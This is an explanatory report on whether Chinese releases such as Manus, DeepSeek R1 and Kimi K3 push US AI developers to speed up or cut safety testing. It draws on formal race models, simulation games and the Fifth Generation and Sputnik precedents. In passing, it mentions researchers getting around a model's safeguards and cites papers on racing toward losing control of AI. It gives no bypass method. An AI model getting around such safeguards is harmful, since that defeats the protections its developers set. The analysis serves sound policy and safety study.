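# Do foreign advances in autonomous AI agents put competitive pressure on US AI development?

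## What counts as competitive pressure from abroad

On 6 March 2025 Butterfly Effect, a start-up with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, opened an invitation-only preview of Manus, a program that takes a short instruction and carries out the task on its own on a remote computer. In the launch video it sorted résumés, looked for correlations between stocks and searched for affordable property in New York. Luu's *New Chinese AI agent Manus sparks industry buzz* (2025) noted that within a week media outlets had dubbed it the "second DeepSeek moment". DeepSeek is the Chinese developer whose cheap language model had unsettled American technology shares that January. Axios' *New Chinese AI agent draws DeepSeek comparison* described observers in the United States who worried that China was catching up. But Fortune reported that American developers had already been racing to build agents for months. Before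 Manus appeared, OpenAI had released Operator, which uses a web browser, and Deep Research, which writes cited reports. Manus also ran partly on Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, according to Manus's chief scientist.

Releases of this kind regularly bring calls for American developers to go faster, but companies, the government and the armed forces may not act on them. In this report, competitive pressure exists when a rival's advance causes a developer or government to act differently from how it would otherwise have acted. Race dynamics are a narrower pattern in which each side speeds up, or takes less care, because the other side does. If an American company cut its prices in response to a cheap Chinese model, that would be competitive pressure without race dynamics. The same would be true if American developers sped up in response to a Chinese advance and Chinese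 developers did not react.

### Agents, models and the releases that recur

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a browser or a code editor, to carry out a task of many steps with little human direction. The language model at its centre only takes in text (and sometimes images) and produces text. Software around the model, which developers call a harness, gives the model a list of its tools, carries out the actions specified in its output, returns the results and repeats the cycle until the task ends or it reaches a limit. An agent product includes the model, the harness and the tools. An agentic model is a language model that its developer trains or sells mainly for use in a harness.

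Six foreign releases come up repeatedly in the evidence. Five are open-weight models, meaning the developer publishes the parameters (the numbers set during training) and anyone with the hardware can run the model.

- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, puts it about level with OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science.
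- 6 March 2025: Manus, a closed agent product that runs on Claude and on adapted versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.
- 6 November 2025: Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter open-weight model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, as Willison (2025) recorded in *Kimi K2 Thinking*. The company claims that it can make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human help.
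- 24 April 2026: DeepSeek V4, a preview of two open-weight models for which DeepSeek (2026) claimed the best open-source results in agentic coding.
- June 2026: GLM-5.2, an open-weight model for long tasks from the Chinese start-up Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at the command line, the GLM-5 Team (2026), in *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, reports 81.0 for it and 85.0 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.
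- 16 July 2026: Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model for long coding and office tasks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) places it behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The weights followed after the launch, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) confirmed.

Only Manus is an agent product. R1, the release with the longest record of consequences, was a general reasoning model, so any argument from R1 to agents is an argument by analogy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Why Manus Matters* (2025) questioned that analogy from the start. It contrasted DeepSeek, which trains its own models and wants to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that does most cognitive work at least as well as people), with Manus, an impressive if glitchy product that relied on other companies' models and so revealed little about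 what Chinese developers could train.

Which American companies feel the pressure also depends on whether the foreign advance is a product or a model. Manus, a product, competed with Deep Research for users, whereas an open-weight model can become part of an American product. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Cursor, an American coding start-up, used a Kimi model to help build its agent Composer 2. GLM-5.2 can be used in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, according to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*, and DeepSeek advertises the same for V4. A strong Chinese model therefore hurts American companies that sell access to models but quite possibly helps those that build agents on top of them.

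It is less clear how far a strong model makes a strong agent. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* warns in a footnote that the chat mode on the company's website, which has fewer tools and allows fewer rounds of tool use, may not reproduce the published scores. K3 can become erratic if the harness doesn't return all of its earlier reasoning. But on some tasks the choice of harness hardly matters. On DeepSWE, a coding test, K3 scored 67.5 in Moonshot's own harness and 67.3 in another.

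Pressure also depends on what people in the United States believe about a release, and their information is often second-hand. Gordon reported on launch day that Moonshot claimed K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5 and beat GPT-5.6 Sol by a wide margin. In Moonshot's announcement, those words describe one experiment, in which each model had up to 24 hours to speed up low-level code for graphics chips. A decision-maker who read only the news story would have overestimated the rival and might have acted on that belief.

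All six releases come from companies founded in China, though Butterfly Effect moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025. This is mainly because China is the closest competitor. The United States has outpaced every other country in model capabilities and research, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (September 2026), and China is the one catching up fast. American officials also name China when they talk of a race. European governments, by contrast, are anxious about depending on American technology, according to the former White House official R. David Edelman in Brookings' podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026). Because the evidence is about China, it mixes commercial rivalry with military and political rivalry. An equally good model from an allied country would compete for the same customers but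 probably wouldn't lead American officials to talk of a race in the same way, though there is no comparable case to check.

### The counterfactual test

Suppose an American company plans to release an agent in June but moves the release to April in response to Manus. The foreign release has moved the date by two months. If the company had always planned to release in April, Manus did not affect the date, even if the company's executives often mention China in interviews. We therefore have to estimate the difference between what the company did and what it would have done without the foreign release, though we can observe only what it did.

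The comparison can also reveal pressure that causes no visible change. If a company would have paused for another month of safety testing but doesn't because a Chinese model is close behind, it seems to outsiders to be carrying on as normal. Whether a company talks about China is therefore a poor guide to whether Chinese competition has changed its plans.

Nobody can observe a 2025 without R1, so the comparison depends on indirect evidence, such as budgets and schedules set before the release and differences between companies that it threatened more and less. It also helps to know whether a release was a surprise. Gordon wrote that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027, so American companies probably made little allowance for K3 in their spring 2026 plans. A change of plan in late July is therefore stronger evidence of pressure than it would be if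 everyone had expected the release. If companies expect a strong Chinese model and prepare for it, they may change nothing when it arrives, although the expectation has been affecting their conduct for months. Finding no reaction to one release therefore does not rule out pressure from China in general.

Even share price changes, which can be dated exactly, are hard to attribute to a foreign model release. Taboga compared price changes around the releases of R1 and K3 but declined to treat them as causal estimates, because both periods fell in an earnings season and the K3 period also overlapped with a wider fall in semiconductor stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Company and government decisions take longer to form than prices and are harder to date.

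American plans made before a foreign release are easy to mistake for a response to it. On 21 January 2025, one day after R1 came out, President Trump announced Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX with a stated commitment of up to $500 billion in AI infrastructure. The four companies would have needed more than a day to arrange a project of that size. The summer of 2026 is harder to judge. Taboga writes that American companies responded to K3 with rapid product releases, and The Korea Times reported that K3 fell from third place in July to ninth by September in the ranking of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, as newer American models overtook it. Developing a frontier model (one at the highest level of capability yet released) usually takes many months, so most of those models were almost certainly under way before K3 appeared. K3 is unlikely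 to be why companies developed them, but it may have affected their release dates, their prices or the time developers spent on testing.

American companies also put competitive pressure on one another. On the Brookings podcast, Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology there, described a race among American laboratories to reach AGI first. He said this race was driving their spending on data centres, which estimates put at a trillion dollars or more for the following year. This was his expert judgment, and he gave no measurement of how much each rivalry contributes. The two models ahead of Moonshot's K3 at its launch came from Anthropic and OpenAI, so each of those companies had a stronger rival at home than in Beijing and would have had reason to hurry even if Moonshot had never existed. An acceleration that follows a Chinese release therefore cannot be attributed to China without first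 accounting for domestic competition.

People sometimes cite a foreign threat to justify a decision they made for other reasons. Describing AI development as a race that one country will win helps anyone who already wants more power stations or fewer rules. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, observed that the Trump administration often uses the race to explain its drive to expand energy production and limit regulation of AI companies. Edelman called the race "a rationalization of policy, sort of a post facto", though he granted that some people in both countries sincerely believe in it. This is one former official's judgement, and motives are hard to check. A pretext can also have real effects. If a politician wins a vote only by citing China, the Chinese advance has changed American conduct, whatever the politician privately thought. It has no effect only if the decision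 would have been the same anyway.

### Four ways to respond

People who say that foreign releases put pressure on the United States usually mean that these releases make US developers speed up. Developers might buy more chips, hire more staff or bring a launch forward to reach a capability or release a product sooner. Taking less care is a different response, in which developers shorten testing, weaken safeguards or drop a safety commitment. The two often go together because testing takes time, but a company can speed up without cutting testing by doubling its computing budget, or cut testing to save money without releasing anything sooner.

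A government can also try to hinder the rival. Export controls on advanced chips are the established example, and a newer target is distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and others of doing this illicitly with its models. On 8 September 2026, the FBI and two other American agencies made a similar accusation against Chinese developers, which Beijing rejected. Hindering the rival does not necessarily speed up any American project, and if it works, it may even relieve the pressure to go faster. However, Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, has said that the shortage of computing power forced the company to concentrate on research and efficiency. If she is right, American controls helped to shape the kind of cheap, capable model that now worries American companies.

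The most ordinary response is to change products or prices. Gordon compared prices for a million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one): $50 for Fable 5, $15 for K3, $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. Edelman said that American companies tell him privately that they are uncomfortable running Chinese open models but do so because these cost about 5% as much as American ones. An American developer that loses customers this way can cut its prices or offer its own open-weight model. Taboga counts the open-weight models that American laboratories released after R1 as partly such a response. That is plausible, although Meta had been publishing the weights of its Llama models well before R1.

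One foreign release can push in several of these directions at once. Before K3 appeared, the US government had temporarily placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the more powerful model underlying it, after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Gordon thought K3 might lead Washington to loosen such controls so that American companies could stay ahead, or might strengthen the officials who want to hold back China's industry. Officials were also discussing support for American open models. Of these responses, only looser controls would directly let American developers bring their most capable models to market sooner, by removing a precaution.

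## Formal models and simulation games

To build a formal model, researchers make assumptions about what each side wants and can do, then work out what each would choose. Such a model can show that an American developer would have reason to cut safety testing if a Chinese rival came close, but not that any developer did so after R1 or K3. Models are useful here because they show what the pressure would depend on, and in several cases changing one assumption reverses the answer. Most of the models below assume a very large prize for whoever first builds AGI or something more powerful. Releasing the best browser agent doesn't bring a lasting military advantage, so a product like Manus probably creates less pressure than these models suggest.

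### How a shrinking lead affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for 0.1 less capability by lowering its safety level by 0.1. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

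A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone.

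Two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a margin Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can let it win, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower, where e is the enmity between the teams. Or the follower can overtake the leader by dropping its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ. Overtaking is no better for the follower as long as s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, or full safety if the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

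If enmity is 0.8 and a foreign release reduces the lead from 0.2 to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls from 0.25 to 0.125 and the probability of disaster rises from 75% to 87.5%. If enmity is only 0.1, the leader takes full precautions with either lead, so the release does not change the probability of disaster.

This calculation uses the follower's enmity, because the leader cuts its precautions to stop the follower from undercutting it. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, so it makes no difference in their paper whose enmity is used. But it could matter between the United States and China. If a Chinese developer badly wanted to avoid an American victory, a leading American developer would be under pressure to cut precautions, whatever the Americans felt about China.

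With more than two teams, only the runner-up affects the leader's choice. Anthropic and OpenAI had the two strongest models when K3 came out, so in this model the gap between them would have determined the leader's safety level, and K3 would have had no effect. This result also assumes equal enmity. Suppose an American runner-up is 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.2, and a Chinese developer is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 0.9. The same calculation limits the leader's safety to 0.5 because of the American rival and to 0.33 because of the Chinese one, so the rival further behind matters more. The model can therefore support either side of the argument over whether domestic or foreign competition matters more, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure enmity well enough to settle it.

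Knowing more about capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both. When everything is public, a leader with a close rival knows that it has to cut precautions. Benchmark scores and open-weight releases provide this kind of information. But when enmity is low and skimping on safety helps a team a lot, public information can be safer than private information.

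This model doesn't include timing, so a smaller lead makes the winner's AI more dangerous but doesn't make it arrive sooner. The result also assumes that a team can gain ground by dropping precautions. A developer would gain less by doing so if it would lose its customers or have to stop training after an accident. In all three cases, the model's risk falls when differences in capability matter more than what teams can gain by taking risks.

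### How a rival's progress affects speed

For speed we need other models, and the oldest comes from the study of armaments. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker, set out two equations in *Generalized Foreign Politics* (1939):

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of armament, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which these change. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, a and b measure how much the cost of its own arms slows its buildup, and g and h stand for grievances or ambitions that would lead it to arm anyway. If ab is greater than kl, both countries' armaments level off. If kl is greater and both have grievances, their armaments grow without limit.

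If x is American spending on frontier AI and y is Chinese spending, k measures competitive pressure on the United States. If k is positive and l is zero, there is pressure without race dynamics. Suppose a, b, g and h are all 1, and k and l are both 0.5. Spending in both countries then settles at 2. If China's own ambition, h, doubles, American spending rises to 2.67. If k were zero, American spending would settle at 1 whatever China did.

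The equations also show why parallel growth is weak evidence of a race. Two countries that ignore each other can both increase their spending for years because of g and h. Richardson's countries don't look ahead or have an endpoint to reach, so they are a poor model for companies trying to be first to a particular capability.

In economists' models of patent races, firms spend on research and the first to finish gets the patent. In Glenn Loury's 1979 model, firms pay for their research at the start. An extra competitor leads each firm to spend less, but the discovery comes sooner on average because more firms are looking. In Tom Lee and Louis Wilde's 1980 model, firms pay as they go, and an extra competitor leads each firm to spend more.

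Later models let one firm get ahead. Drew Fudenberg and colleagues showed in 1983 that even a small lead can make a follower give up if it has no way to leapfrog the leader. The leader can match anything the follower does and still finish first, so the follower would be wasting its money by continuing. A chance of leapfrogging, for example through a breakthrough the leader doesn't expect, keeps the follower in the race. In Christopher Harris and John Vickers's 1987 model, progress is uncertain and takes many steps. The leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows.

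On this theory, American developers should speed up when a foreign developer moves from far behind to just behind, but should react little when one moves from very far behind to far behind. Economists have tested such predictions in other industries. The analogy with AI is imperfect because a patent excludes everyone but the winner, whereas the second company to build a good coding agent can still sell it. A follower may also be able to copy the leader through distillation, which makes falling behind less of a setback and might help explain why DeepSeek and Moonshot kept competing while behind. Such copying would also reduce the leader's reward for being first, weakening one of its reasons to hurry.

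### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

People who favour racing often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes this description and points out that the feared rival may be DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI or China.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, an American policy research organisation, worked out when the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, two identical countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to get AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates,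 the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

Accelerating alone therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than c. If it is smaller, the countries are in a coordination game, in which mutual restraint is as stable as mutual acceleration and better for both. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, the gain is 20, and the American payoffs are as follows.

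| What the countries do | US payoff if c = 10 | US payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Only the US accelerates | 70 | 50 |
| Only China accelerates | 30 | 10 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

When c is 10, the United States should accelerate whatever China does. So if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, news that China is accelerating, such as a model release, puts no additional pressure on the United States unless it changes American estimates of the prize or the odds. People who cite the dilemma to explain a reaction to a particular Chinese model seem to miss this.

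When c is 30, the United States does better by accelerating only if it believes the chance that China is accelerating is above one in three. A strong Chinese model could push American estimates above that threshold.

In both versions, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too. This follows from the assumption that one country's acceleration already brings the whole cost, so the second country adds no danger by accelerating. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that later work could change. In the example, if the second country's acceleration added more than 20 to the cost, the United States would do better to stay at baseline while China raced.

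They also let the countries choose repeatedly until someone develops AGI. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and the cautious pace brings a high payoff in the meantime. Suppose each country commits to one pace for the whole game and c is 10. If the chance of AGI in each round is 10%, mutual restraint holds as long as the payoff from caution is at least about 1.1 higher per round than the payoff from accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it has to be 10 higher. Even the lower figure could be hard for companies to meet, because they usually expect to earn more by releasing better agents sooner. Restraint would also be harder to sustain if American officials took a foreign agent as evidence that AGI is close.

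Critics of racing dispute the payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, identify four assumptions behind the case for racing:

- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls it first can dominate everyone else.
- A country's security depends on who that is.
- Some other actor is racing or is likely to.

They argue that racing is in nobody's interest, even the likely winner's, because it makes catastrophe more likely and encourages opponents to race. They concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but consider such certainty implausible. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind racing also imply that it is dangerous. If superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival, a race raises the risks of great-power war and of losing control of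 the technology. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which both sides prefer joint restraint and each has reason to race only if it doubts the other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding cumulative risks, such as misuse and proliferation, could create conditions for cooperation.

Distrust can arise even if neither side wants to attack. In the security dilemma, which Robert Jervis analysed in 1978, a state arms to protect itself, and others arm in response because they can't tell whether its weapons are for defence or attack. Agents that find flaws in software fit this description well, since a government can use them to repair its own systems or to break into someone else's. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI is harder to count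 than planes or missiles, so the two sides are likely to disagree about who is ahead. The paper also reports doubts about how decisive a lead would be. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, and other analysts think espionage would soon erase any advantage. If they are right, A − B is smaller than advocates of racing suppose, and the case for accelerating is weaker.

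### Several companies and a shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing laboratories in one country. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human experts in every field. Each laboratory decides what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Reaching the second kind of AI earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three stood to gain. A laboratory one year ahead of two tied rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are tied.

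Each extra month of delay lowers the total danger by leaving more time for safety research. Gan calculates that a racing laboratory accepts the delay only if the reduction is at least 8.3% a month, measured as a fall of 0.083 in cumulative hazard (the monthly danger added up over the whole period). Of this, 0.25 percentage points reflect ordinary impatience, 0.5 arise because the laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds, and 7.5 come from the fear of losing the prize. Under a common rule that sets one research share for every laboratory, a reduction of 0.25 points is enough, because someone wins the prize in any case.

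In Gan's model, the three racing laboratories get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The common rule lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to 6%. But the 18 months and the 75% are inputs taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the competition to produce that result. The paper therefore calculates how much competition would have to matter for laboratories to move this fast, but doesn't establish that they will. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

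The model doesn't include foreign laboratories, so the closest equivalent to a Chinese company catching up is a fourth domestic laboratory. With four, each devotes 95% of its computing power to capability research, the most the model allows, and the period shrinks to 14.6 months. This result assumes that total danger stays constant as laboratories join, so each takes into account a smaller share of the danger it adds. If each laboratory instead adds a fixed amount of danger, each has slightly less reason to hurry with four than with three, though total risk still rises. The model also assumes that the laboratories are identical, whereas Moonshot has complained of a shortage of computing power.

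Competition can also undo some of the benefit of extra safety work. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every laboratory devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the laboratories increase their research share from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%. One laboratory acting alone also reduces the risk less than a common rule would. If it cuts its research share to 0.06%, the level the rule would set, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35% and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%.

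In the model, if every laboratory publishes its capability findings at once, all of them slow to the pace of the common rule. No laboratory can get ahead, and each one's research moves all of them towards the same danger, so each takes into account all the danger it adds. Chinese open-weight releases don't meet these conditions, because the weights are published after a delay and needn't include the research behind them, and the leading American companies keep much of their own work private. American laboratories can therefore still get ahead and have a reason to try.

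Openness about capabilities may also help by making it easier to sustain pacing, a deliberate slowdown that lets safety work keep up. Gan describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Companies or countries that agree to slow down need some way to see whether the others are complying. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge of capabilities usually adds danger, but the teams in their model make one choice and can't agree to slow down.

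### Simulated races

Simulation games replace equations with people, who can bargain, bluff and make mistakes. In *Intelligence Rising*, two teams usually play governments, typically the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort, without knowing what the others have chosen. Teams can keep actions secret. A facilitator, often using dice, decides what happens, including whether a team's most advanced AI is safe.

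Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play*, tested an early version of the game at more than 30 events. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, reported what three facilitators observed in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. Most groups had 8 to 12 players. Players included many students and staff of AI companies, think tanks and insurers, and at least 39 of the games had some players with expert knowledge of AI.

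When all research was public, the company teams almost always raced each other. Companies close to the most advanced AI tended to ignore safety until the end or tried to get governments to pay for it. In most games, governments also raced indirectly by funding or backing companies, and in a large minority they competed directly, often after trying to nationalise a company. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and players often broke those agreements.

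In quite a few games, the runner-up, usually a government allied with a company, also sabotaged the leader to stop it from finishing. China was more likely to respond with force when two American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety. A race within the United States could therefore provoke a foreign reaction, which reverses the usual claim that foreign advances put pressure on American development.

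However, the game's design limited the players' choice about whether to race. The designers gave teams victory conditions and built the game so that companies would pull ahead unless governments acted early. The three facilitators had helped design the game and co-wrote the paper. Written records covered only 17 of the 43 games. Many players came from circles already worried about AI risk, and all five conference games took place at effective altruism events. The high frequency of races in these games is therefore weak evidence about real companies.

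Behaviour that the rules didn't require is more informative, though it may still reflect what players expected of each country. Players representing the Chinese government and a Chinese company spent most turns at the same table, planning together, although nobody had told them to. American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often. The facilitators were also recalling games that differed in many ways at once, so their account can't isolate the effect of a rival catching up. Isolating it would require comparable groups to play the same scenario, some with a large Chinese lag and others with a small one. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises that come closer to the American decision itself, because participants face a national security crisis involving advanced AI and discuss it with a simulated National Security Advisor.

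## Earlier technology races

For some past foreign advances, historians have been able to read the files and interview the officials who reacted, whereas equations and games can only suggest how people might react. The closest case is Japan's Fifth Generation computer project of the 1980s, which concerned AI and came from a commercial rival. Sputnik and the missile gap involved a military rival. None of these cases concerns today's agents or language models, although the Pentagon's response to Japan included a driverless vehicle and an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, both early attempts at machines that act with little human direction.

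### How Americans read the Fifth Generation project

In the autumn of 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced plans for a new kind of computer, the Fifth Generation. It would use logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the machine works out what follows from them, with many processors sharing the work. Supercomputers of the time were designed for fast arithmetic. The ministry and Japanese manufacturers set up a joint institute in 1982. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the eventual investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

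Japanese companies had already overtaken American ones in memory chips, and many Americans expected the same to happen in AI. In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued that it would. According to *Strategic Computing*, a history of the American response (Roland and Shiman, 2002), many computer scientists thought Feigenbaum alarmist, but Congress listened to him. He recommended that Congress turn to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which had long funded his work. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide on the House Armed Services Committee, told DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, that the agency seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. Cooper was asking for $50 million to start an AI programme, and Battista wanted him to spend substantially more.

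The officials seeking the money were less worried about Japan than the politicians offering it. Cooper and Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, went to see Japan's work and concluded that the country was far behind and had taken the wrong technical path. They still used the threat to argue for funding. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later admitted, and said he had gone to Japan specifically to collect material for the argument.

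### What the American programmes owed to Japan

American companies responded first. Michael Dertouzos, the director of MIT's computer science laboratory, had been writing to company presidents about the danger from Japan. Partly because of his warnings, William Norris, the chairman of Control Data, called eighteen industry leaders to a meeting in Orlando early in 1982. They founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium in which competing companies paid for joint research on software, computer architecture, chip packaging and design tools. By 1985 it had 21 members and a research budget approaching $70 million. IBM and AT&T stayed out, perhaps because they had recently been through antitrust cases. In 1984 Congress cut the potential antitrust damages for such ventures by two-thirds.

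MCC is reasonable evidence of competitive pressure, since American computer companies did not usually pool their research. But the pressure led them to cooperate with domestic rivals, which is not what people normally mean by a race.

The government's programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative, had an earlier origin. Kahn believed that budget cuts in the mid-1970s had left university computer scientists short of money, and that chips, computer architecture and AI were all ready for large advances. He took the idea to Cooper in the autumn of 1981, at the same time as Japan unveiled its plans, which Roland and Shiman say was a coincidence. In September 1982 Kahn drafted a proposal for $648 million to $730 million over six years and justified it by competition with Japan. When he redrafted it in May 1983, he replaced Japan with the Soviet Union but kept the same three fields of research,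 so foreign competition was probably more his argument for the programme than his reason for wanting it.

Others who wanted more computer research also saw Japan as helpful to their cause. According to an American report from the mid-1980s (put online by the Nautilus Institute, 2012), the Japanese "may have done a great service" by drawing attention to the need for rapid advances.

Japan may still have made a difference. President Reagan signed the programme's first funding into law on 8 December 1983, adding to DARPA's existing computing budget. Battista's wish to spend more than Cooper had asked for suggests that fear of Japan made Congress more generous. But Reagan had asked for an extra $32.6 billion for the 1982 defence budget alone, so military research was easy to fund that decade with or without Japan. Roland and Shiman attribute the programme to Kahn's ideas, Reagan's military build-up,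 the Japanese project and the partnership between Kahn and Cooper, and they decline to guess what would have happened without any one of these. My best reading of their evidence is that without Japan the programme would have been smaller or later, but would still have happened.

Alarm about Japan protected the programme's funding only briefly. The programme lost funds in 1986 and 1987 when Congress tried to reduce the federal deficit, while Reagan shielded his missile defence project from the cuts.

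The need to win over Congress and the armed services also changed what the researchers worked on. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* attributes much of Cooper's success in Washington to his willingness to promise specific applications, though Kahn thought nobody could honestly make such promises in advance. Cooper's plan offered the army a driverless reconnaissance vehicle, the air force an assistant to help pilots plan missions and assess threats, and the navy a system for managing battles.

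DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle was supposed to cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. DARPA added an early demonstration in May 1985, six months before the first planned one, possibly to have something to show during budget hearings. The contractor, Martin Marietta, had no time to risk experimental technology, so it bought most of the components off the shelf. The vehicle covered about a kilometre of paved road in just under 18 minutes, roughly walking pace. MIT, whose vision research was meant to feed into the vehicle, did not get its contract until August. The demonstration succeeded, but the hurry left little room for the research that the programme existed to support.

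### How the two projects ended

DARPA spent just over $1 billion on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993, more than twice the cost of the Japanese project. It cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's assistant, though the assistant yielded some useful components. Computer vision and general-purpose expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists) fell well short of the plan. Speech recognition met or exceeded its goals, and the programme helped make computers with many parallel processors practical. The programme never achieved the machine intelligence that Cooper and Kahn had promised, and DARPA let it end quietly while moving on to high-performance computing.

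By the time the main Japanese project ended in 1992, its engineers had built five models of parallel computer, one with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum. The German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel praised the technical results, including the gains from parallel processing, in his *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), but the project did not lead to commercial success. In *Japan's technology policy*, Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) reply that the government meant the project only to support basic research for the whole world's benefit, not to make Japanese industry more competitive. This explanation conveniently excuses the lack of products, but if it is true, Americans had mistaken a research programme for an attempt to capture a market.

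The American lead over Japan in AI and software grew during the decade. Strategic Computing is hard to credit with much of this, because even some of its supporters thought Japan had taken the wrong approach from the start.

### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Within a year the United States had a civilian space agency, NASA, and a new military research agency, ARPA, later renamed DARPA. President Eisenhower also created a post to direct research across the Defense Department, and Congress passed the National Defense Education Act to train more scientists and engineers.

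Sputnik changed who ran American rocketry and how much money they had, but much of the technical work was already under way. The Eisenhower administration had announced plans for an American satellite in 1955. The armed services were developing long-range missiles before Sputnik, often duplicating one another's work, and Eisenhower had appointed officials in 1956 and 1957 to sort out the confusion. The army could launch the first American satellite less than four months after Sputnik only because it already had a suitable rocket. NASA took over the staff and laboratories of an aeronautics agency founded in 1915.

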